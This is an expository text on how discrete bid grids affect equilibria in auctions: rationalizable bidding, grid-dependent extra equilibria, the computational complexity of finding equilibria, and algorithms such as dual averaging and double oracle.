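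An experimenter can choose the grids of values and bids so that the continuous strategy is an exact equilibrium. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon's method allows only the bids that bidders with evenly spaced values would make in the continuous equilibrium, adjusts the probabilities of the values to match, and has nobody win if there is a tie. For a first-price auction with n bidders and uniformly distributed values, the values are multiples of n and the bids are multiples of n − 1.

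With three bidders, the values are 0, 3, 6 and so on, and the bids are 0, 2, 4 and so on. Suppose the rivals bid two-thirds of their values. A bid of 2j beats a rival who has one of the j lowest values, so the expected profit of a bidder with value 3k is proportional to (3k − 2j)j². This is highest at j = k, so he also bids two-thirds of his value.

Adding a single allowed bid can break the design. If the rules allowed a bid of 3 as well, a bidder with value 6 would switch to it from 4, since he would beat the same rivals and pay less. Real auctions are also unlikely to fit the pattern, because with three bidders and steps of £10,000, every possible value would have to be a multiple of £15,000.

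Paarsch and Robert ask, without using the continuous model, whether any distribution of values could make the observed bid frequencies an equilibrium. Suppose that in two-bidder auctions where a coin toss breaks ties, 40% of bidders stay out, 10% bid 1, 10% bid 2 and 40% bid 3. Bids of 1, 2 and 3 then win with probabilities 0.45, 0.55 and 0.8. A bidder prefers 2 to 1 only if his value is at least 6.5, and prefers 2 to 3 only if it is at most 5.2. No value makes 2 the best bid, so apart from sampling error these frequencies cannot come from a symmetric equilibrium.

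### Many bidders and a fixed grid

A grid can also strengthen a prediction. *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions* (Dekel and Wolinsky, 2003) assumes only that bidders are rational, that their beliefs about values meet certain conditions, and that all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Even without assuming equilibrium, it shows that with a fixed grid and enough bidders, everyone with a positive value bids exactly one tick below it.

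The proof repeatedly deletes bids that are worse than some other bid.

1. Nobody bids his value or more. This rules out the highest bids first and then works down the grid.
2. Take a bidder with the highest value, and consider the lowest bid that anyone with this value might still make. If a rival with the same value bids more, the low bid loses. If many such rivals make the same low bid, it wins only a small share of the ties. It could be worthwhile only if few rivals share his value, which is very unlikely with many bidders. Bidding one tick below his value is therefore better.
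3. A bidder with the next value down can win only if nobody has the highest value. Given that, the same argument applies to him, and so on down the grid.

The conditions on beliefs require each bidder to think that he might have the highest value and that, if he does, it is very likely that more than a few rivals share it. Independent values satisfy both conditions if every value has at least some fixed positive probability and there are enough bidders. For independent values, *On Rationalizability and Beliefs in Discrete Private-Value First-Price Auctions* (Robles and Shimoji, 2012) gives weaker conditions, which do not always require many bidders.

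The finite set of bids is essential. On a continuum, a very small bid can be a best reply to rivals who bid even less, whose bids are best replies to still smaller ones, without end, whereas on a grid this chain stops at the lowest bid. Dekel and Wolinsky cite work by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi showing that, on a continuum, every positive bid up to some level above the equilibrium bid is consistent with rationality.

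The grid's equilibrium predictions remain close to the continuous ones. In Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon's first-price auction with 1,000 possible values, where tied bidders all lose, bidding one tick below one's value becomes an equilibrium once there are roughly 700 bidders. With that many bidders, the continuous formula gives a bid of 699/700 of one's value, which differs from the grid bid by less than about a tick.

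### Extra equilibria on a grid of strategies

A grid can also restrict strategies instead of bids. In another example by Reeves and Wellman, two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 each choose a fraction w and bid that fraction of their value in a first-price auction. If w can vary continuously, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 1/2. If w must be a multiple of 0.05, there are at least two equilibria, one where both choose 0.45 and one where both choose 0.50.

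A bidder who chooses w against a rival who chooses r earns an average of w(1 − w)/(3r) if w is at most r, and (1 − w)(1/2 − r²/(6w²)) if w is higher. When both choose 0.45, each earns 0.1833. A bidder who moves alone to 0.50 earns 0.1825, and one who moves to 0.40 earns 0.1778, so neither gains by moving. The best reply off the grid is about 0.469, which earns 0.1840. The extra equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the continuous game with ε of about 0.0007.

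Bidders in the real auction may bid any amount, not just a fixed fraction of their value. If a rival bids 0.45 of his value, a bidder's best reply is to bid half her own value, up to a maximum bid of 0.45. Whatever her value, switching to this reply from bidding 0.45 of her value raises her expected payoff by at most 0.0046.

The extra equilibrium also approaches 1/2 as the steps shrink. With steps of 0.01, the symmetric equilibria are 0.49 and 0.50, and at 0.49 no type can gain more than about 0.0002 by changing its bid. When steps are small, a bidder more than about 1.25 steps below 1/2 will move up one step, so on grids that include 1/2 the only extra equilibrium is the point just below it. In this example a finer grid shrinks the error toward zero, though Reeves and Wellman warn that finite approximations can mislead.

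### Checking whether a prediction depends on the grid

When varying the tick to check a result, it is safer to include neighbouring grid sizes, such as 40 and 41, because repeatedly halving the tick can hide a problem. Testing auctions with 10, 20 and 40 values would not reveal the missing equilibrium at 11, because all three numbers are even. The value of the Sion–Wolfe game also differs between even and odd grids.

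Shifting the grid tests whether a result depends on particular points. If w may be 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on, the symmetric equilibria are 0.475 and 0.525. The values 0.45 and 0.50 are no longer available, but bidders are still predicted to bid about half their value.

If ties hardly matter, changing the tie-breaking rule should make little difference to the predicted bids. In the two-bidder auction with 11 values, bidding half one's value, rounded down, is an exact equilibrium when nobody wins a tie, and only one type can gain by deviating from it when a coin toss decides ties. But Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon note that if every bidder who ties for the highest bid wins, it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid 0, whatever their values. The prediction can therefore depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule, and using a finer grid will not show which rule is right.

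How close a grid equilibrium looks to the continuous one can depend on what is compared. In the all-pay auction with known values, the grid equilibria that use only odd bids are close to the continuous equilibrium in payoffs and in the chance of bidding at most a given amount, but not in the probability of each bid. Another useful check is to calculate how much each type could gain by bidding off the grid. In a first-price or all-pay auction with private values, a gain of more than one tick points to an error in the computation or to missing bids.

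## How hard is it to compute the equilibrium that Nash's theorem guarantees?

Nash's theorem guarantees that every grid game has an equilibrium, but it gives no efficient way to find one. Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier if one avoids writing out the whole game.

### How the cost grows with the grid

Suppose n bidders each have m possible values and k permitted bids. Each bidder has kᵐ pure strategies, and a full table of the game has kᵐⁿ combinations of strategies. With 10 values and 11 bids, a single bidder has about 26 billion pure strategies. Halving the gap between bids gives 21 bids and about 17 trillion strategies.

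Treating each type as a separate player, as before, avoids this table, because a profile then needs only n × m × k probabilities. Two bidders with 10 values and 11 bids need 220 probabilities, and halving the tick raises this to 420.

Calculating a bidder's chance of winning also looks expensive, because any group of rivals might tie with him. In their 2024 paper on discrete auctions, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues avoid listing the groups by adding rivals one at a time. Fix a bid b, and let T(j, r) be the probability that, among the first j rivals, exactly r bid b and the others bid less. If the next rival bids b with probability g and less with probability G, then

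T(j + 1, r + 1) = g × T(j, r) + G × T(j, r + 1).

Suppose each of two rivals bids b with probability 0.3 and less with probability 0.5. Then b is the sole highest bid with probability 0.25, ties for highest with one rival with probability 0.30, and ties with both with probability 0.09. If ties are settled at random, b wins with probability 0.25 + 0.30/2 + 0.09/3 = 0.43. The number of steps in this calculation grows only with the square of the number of bidders, so a computer can quickly compare every bid for every type and check that nobody gains by deviating.

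### PPAD

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. They use a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994, to study whether equilibria can be found efficiently.

The basic PPAD problem concerns a finite collection of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program finds the arrows at any given point. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path that starts there cannot return to a point it has already visited, because the start has no arrow in and every other point has at most one, so the path must end. The task is to find any point, other than the known start, where a path starts or ends. If 100 binary digits label each point, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ points, and following the path could take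 longer than any computer could run.

Sperner's lemma, used earlier to prove Brouwer's theorem, has this structure. The points are small cells, the arrows connect neighbouring cells, and a path ends at a cell that has all the labels.

A problem is PPAD-complete if one can efficiently translate it into the path problem and vice versa. An efficient algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore solve them all. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) credits Chen, Deng and Teng with the proof for two-player games. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for these problems, but nobody has proved it.

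NP-completeness, a better-known kind of hardness, applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a logical circuit can ever output "true". It does not suit the search for a mixed equilibrium, because the answer to "Does one exist?" is always yes.

### First-price auctions that encode other problems

Equilibria can be hard to compute even in auctions, which have much more structure than arbitrary games. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies auctions in which bidders have continuous values and finitely many permitted bids, and ties are broken at random. Beliefs are independent but subjective, so bidders 1 and 2 may disagree about how much bidder 3 is likely to value the item. A pure equilibrium always exists in this model, but finding even a pure ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε.

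An exact equilibrium may involve irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write down in full. Finding one is complete for FIXP, a related class of problems about finding exact fixed points. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues explain that this result is about finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium, whereas the PPAD result is about finding strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating.

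The 2024 paper keeps subjective beliefs and random tie-breaking but makes values discrete too. A pure equilibrium may then not exist. One auction with two bidders, two possible values and bids in twelfths has no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/72. Deciding whether an auction has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it has a pure ε-equilibrium for a given ε below 1/180.

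The proof makes bidders act as parts of a logical circuit. They value the item at 0, 2.25 or 10 and may bid 0, 1, 2 or 3. A bidder represents "false" by bidding 1 at value 2.25 and 2 at value 10, and "true" by bidding 2 at value 2.25 and 3 at value 10. Suppose bidder B thinks that bidder A's value is 2.25 with probability 0.94 and 0 otherwise, and that everyone else's value is 0. The table shows B's expected payoffs.

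| B's bid | A false, B's value 2.25 | A false, B's value 10 | A true, B's value 2.25 | A true, B's value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 4.77 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8.00 | 0.13 | 4.24 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 7.00 | −0.75 | 7.00 |

B's best reply is to copy A, since a bid of 0 earns less than the best bid in each column. A need not react to B, because A may believe that B's value is always 0. Other beliefs make a bidder reverse A's answer or combine the answers of two bidders. The last two bidders can both play best replies only if the circuit outputs "true", so the auction has a pure equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output "true".

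Mixed equilibria always exist in these auctions, but finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete.

### When bidders share the same beliefs

Subjective beliefs make these proofs easier because each bidder can ignore almost everyone else. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, assume instead that values are independent and that all bidders agree on the distributions, with continuous values and discrete bids. Their tie-breaking rule can set different odds for each pair or trio of tied bidders but breaks larger ties evenly. Finding an approximate pure equilibrium is then PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks as a power of 1/n, even with only three possible bids.

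If every tie is broken evenly, Chen and Peng can find an approximate equilibrium for n bidders in time proportional to n⁴ for any fixed ε, where ε limits how much a bidder could gain by changing his bids, averaged over his possible values. They can convert this into a limit of (2n + 10)√ε on the gain at every possible value. With 10 bidders, bringing that limit down to 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00001.

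When bidders' values are correlated, the problem is hard even without unusual tie-breaking or disagreement between bidders. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether a discrete auction with correlated values has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, proved that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even when the only allowed bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5.

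The proof by Chen and colleagues begins with a game in which each bidder has a known value and chooses a bid, after which a random draw selects who takes part in the auction. Building a circuit requires one bidder to copy another without influencing him, but in an auction each participant's bid affects the others. Chen and colleagues therefore design groups of auctions whose effects on the copied bidder cancel out. They also make these auctions much more likely than the others in which the copying bidder takes part, so that these auctions largely determine his bid. Correlated values can then imitate the random draw by giving a value of 0 to everyone who should be left out.

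| Paper | Values | Beliefs | Ties | Problem and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021 | Continuous | Subjective, independent | Random | Approximate pure: PPAD-complete. Exact pure: FIXP-complete |
| Chen and Peng, 2023 | Continuous | Common, independent | Special odds for two or three tied bidders | Approximate pure: PPAD-complete |
| Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2024 | Discrete | Subjective, independent | Random | Whether a pure one exists: NP-complete. Approximate mixed: PPAD-complete |
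| Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2025 | Discrete | Common, correlated | Random | Whether a pure one exists: NP-hard |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Discrete | Common, correlated | Random | Approximate mixed: PPAD-complete |

The standard private-values model with common independent beliefs and random tie-breaking is missing from this table. According to Chen and colleagues, its complexity "remains wide open" when bidders may have different distributions.

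### Translating between discrete and continuous values

The 2024 paper also shows that mixed equilibria with discrete values correspond closely to pure equilibria with continuous values. For example, in the earlier auction with values of 0 and 8 ticks, a bidder with value 8 bids 1, 3 or 4 with probabilities 2/9, 2/3 and 1/9.

If the high value is instead spread evenly between 7.9 and 8, the lowest 2/9 of these types can bid 1, the next 2/3 can bid 3 and the top 1/9 can bid 4. Rivals face the same distribution of bids as before, but no type has to randomise. Each type's value is within 0.1 of 8, so no type can gain more than 0.1 by changing its bid.

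To translate equilibria between discrete and continuous values, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues spread each discrete value over an interval of width δ, or group continuous values into cells no wider than δ. Either translation adds at most δ to the equilibrium error. Going from discrete to continuous values requires monotone mixed strategies, meaning that a bidder's highest possible bid at one value is no more than his lowest possible bid at any higher value. Because of this restriction, they prove directly that finding general mixed equilibria is hard, instead of translating the 2021 result.

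### Efficient algorithms for special cases

If all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, the algorithm in the 2024 paper finds an approximate symmetric equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed ε. It assumes that higher values never lead to lower bids, tries every way of matching values to bids, and solves a system of polynomial inequalities for the probabilities in each case. With k bids, the running time can grow as (nkm) to the power k².

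The algorithm first shortens the list to about 2/ε bids, as described earlier, so that k does not grow with the original grid. This shortening is reliable if the original bids are evenly spaced. For ε = 0.1, the algorithm keeps 20 bids and the exponent is 400, so running in polynomial time does not make the method practical.

In 2026, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a much faster method for continuous values and discrete bids. It guesses the highest type's payoff and works down through the values at which bidders switch bids. The lowest of these values shows whether the guess was too high or too low, so the method can repeatedly halve the range of possible payoffs. Its running time grows with a power of log(1/ε), so extra digits of accuracy take little extra computation.

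With continuous bids, one must look up the distribution of values at a number of points that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, because the formula for the equilibrium bid contains an integral that depends on the whole distribution. The grid method needs the distribution only near the switching points.

Computing an equilibrium can also be manageable when bidders have different value distributions, if values are discrete and bids are continuous. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* gives an algorithm that guesses the highest winning bid, calculates the bid distributions downwards from there, and adjusts the guess until the resulting lowest winning bid matches the one calculated directly. This avoids a bid grid, but it requires ties to go to the tied bidder with the highest value. Under random tie-breaking, there may be no equilibrium, for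 example if bidder 2 always values the item at 1 and bidder 1 values it at 1 or 2 with equal probability.

Another option is to look for a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a bid to each type and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. This is easier to satisfy than a Nash equilibrium because the recommendations can depend on each other. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that one can find an exact correlated equilibrium of a discrete first-price auction in polynomial time, even with subjective beliefs.

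### Linear programming for zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are easier than general ones because linear programming can solve them efficiently. A linear program maximises a sum of variables with fixed weights, subject to limits on other such sums. Here the variables are the probabilities of the maximiser's actions and a guaranteed average payoff, v. The program finds the largest v for which the maximiser earns at least v on average against every action of the minimiser.

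In the Sion–Wolfe game on an even grid, let the maximiser pick 0, g and 1 with probabilities p, q and r, where g is the last grid point before 1/2. Against the minimiser's choices of g, 1/2 and 1, the conditions are

r − p ≥ v, r − q ≥ v, and p + q ≥ v.

Adding the first two inequalities to three times the last gives 2(p + q + r) ≥ 5v. The probabilities add up to 1, so v is at most 2/5, and the probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 achieve this value. Dividing the weights 1, 1 and 3 by their sum gives the minimiser's equilibrium strategy, so solving the program also gives that strategy.

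A grid of 1,001 points needs one such condition for each point. This method usually doesn't apply to auctions because the seller receives the payments, so the bidders' payoffs don't add up to a constant.

### Learning a table of values and bids

Bichler and colleagues use dual averaging to compute equilibria of general auctions. They store a bidder's strategy as a table with a row for each value and a column for each bid. Each entry is the probability that the bidder has that value and makes that bid, so each row adds up to the probability of its value. When the rivals' tables are fixed, the bidder's expected payoff is linear in the entries of his own table.

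One version works as follows.

1. Start with any table for each bidder.
2. Calculate the expected payoff c of every bid at every value against the rivals' current tables.
3. Multiply each entry by e^(ηc), where η is a step size that shrinks over time, and rescale each row to its original total.
4. Stop when no bidder can raise his expected payoff by more than 0.01% on the grid, or after 1,000 rounds.

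Suppose that at some value a bidder is equally likely to make either of two bids, which earn 0.5 and 0.3. With η = 2, the probability of the better bid rises from 0.50 to about 0.60.

Bichler and colleagues ran two versions of dual averaging on a laptop, mostly with 64 values and 64 bids. They then measured how much less the computed strategy earned than the exact equilibrium strategy against rivals who played the equilibrium.

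| Auction | Time | Payoff loss | Typical error in bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, two risk-averse bidders | Under 1 second | 0.1% | 0.007–0.008 |
| First-price, two bidders with affiliated information | 11–16 seconds | 0.2% | 0.012–0.014 |
| Second-price, three bidders with a common value | 10–16 minutes | 0.3–0.7% | 0.019–0.034 |
| Two suppliers bidding for half or all of a contract, uniform costs | 2–3 minutes | 0.9% | 0.015–0.024 |

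An earlier method based on neural networks took about 15 minutes on the last three. The choice of algorithm also matters. In the contract auction, two other learning methods lost 18% and 19%. When costs followed a truncated normal distribution, dual averaging appeared to earn 6% to 8% more than the exact equilibrium strategy. No deviation from an exact equilibrium can earn more, so the benchmark or the measurement must contain an error.

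The table of values and bids has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries for a single-item auction. Calculating payoffs generally requires summing over every combination of the bidders' entries, so each extra bidder multiplies the work by 4,096. With independent private values, the algorithm needs only each bid's chance of winning, so Bichler and colleagues can solve auctions with dozens of bidders in seconds. The table also grows quickly when bids have several parts. In the contract auction, each supplier submits two bids, so 64 levels for each bid and 32 possible costs give 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 entries. A finer grid of costs would have exceeded the computer's memory.

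These results are consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern the worst case and use many bidders with specially chosen beliefs. The tested auctions have few bidders, most of them interchangeable.

If dual averaging converges, its limit is an equilibrium of the grid game, but convergence is not guaranteed. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that learning algorithms converged in first-price and second-price auctions but not in all-pay auctions with known values. Those all-pay auctions have only mixed equilibria, and this kind of learning tends to cycle around a mixed equilibrium instead of settling on it. With private information, the all-pay auction has a pure equilibrium that the algorithms can learn.

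To predict whether learning converges, the 2025 paper scores finite games from 0 to 1 by how close they are to a potential game, in which a single function records every player's gain from deviating. In random games, learning rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and mostly converged when it was above 0.6.

### Adding best replies instead of fixing a grid

Most points in a fixed grid represent actions that nobody uses in equilibrium. The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games, adds an action only when a player would want to use it. It starts with a few actions for each player and solves that small game by linear programming. It then searches all the actions of the original game for each player's best reply to the opponent's strategy in that solution, adds these replies to the small game, and repeats.

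Suppose the chaser and the runner may at first choose only 0. The runner's best reply is 1, so the method adds it to the runner's actions. The chaser's best reply to 1 is also 1, so the method adds it to the chaser's actions too. In the equilibrium of this small game, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average distance is 1/2. Every point between 0 and 1 also gives an average distance of 1/2 against these strategies, so neither player can gain by switching. The method has therefore found an exact equilibrium of the continuous game using two actions per player.

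The method works best when equilibria use few actions. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) uses it for games in which one side plans routes and the other blocks them, because on real road networks these games often have equilibria that use relatively few of the exponentially many possible plans.

*DiffNash* (2026) cites a 2021 version by Lukáš Adam and colleagues for continuous games. If the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, the amount players can gain by switching to a new action must eventually become small. An endless sequence of new actions must include some very close to earlier ones, and these earn almost the same payoff. The earlier actions are already in the small game, so they earn no more than its equilibrium payoff.

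Finding the best reply can itself be difficult. Policy Space Response Oracles, an extension described in *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to find replies in large games. The algorithm in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (2025) accepts approximate best replies and stops when the two players' gains from these replies add up to at most ε. But if the search misses a good reply, the algorithm may stop too early.

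In the Sion–Wolfe game, the method would never stop for a small ε if its search were accurate enough. The lower value is 1/3 and the upper value is 3/7, so the two players' gains always add up to at least 2/21, or about 0.095, apart from search error. Linear programming on a fixed grid finds an exact equilibrium of the grid game but doesn't reveal this gap.
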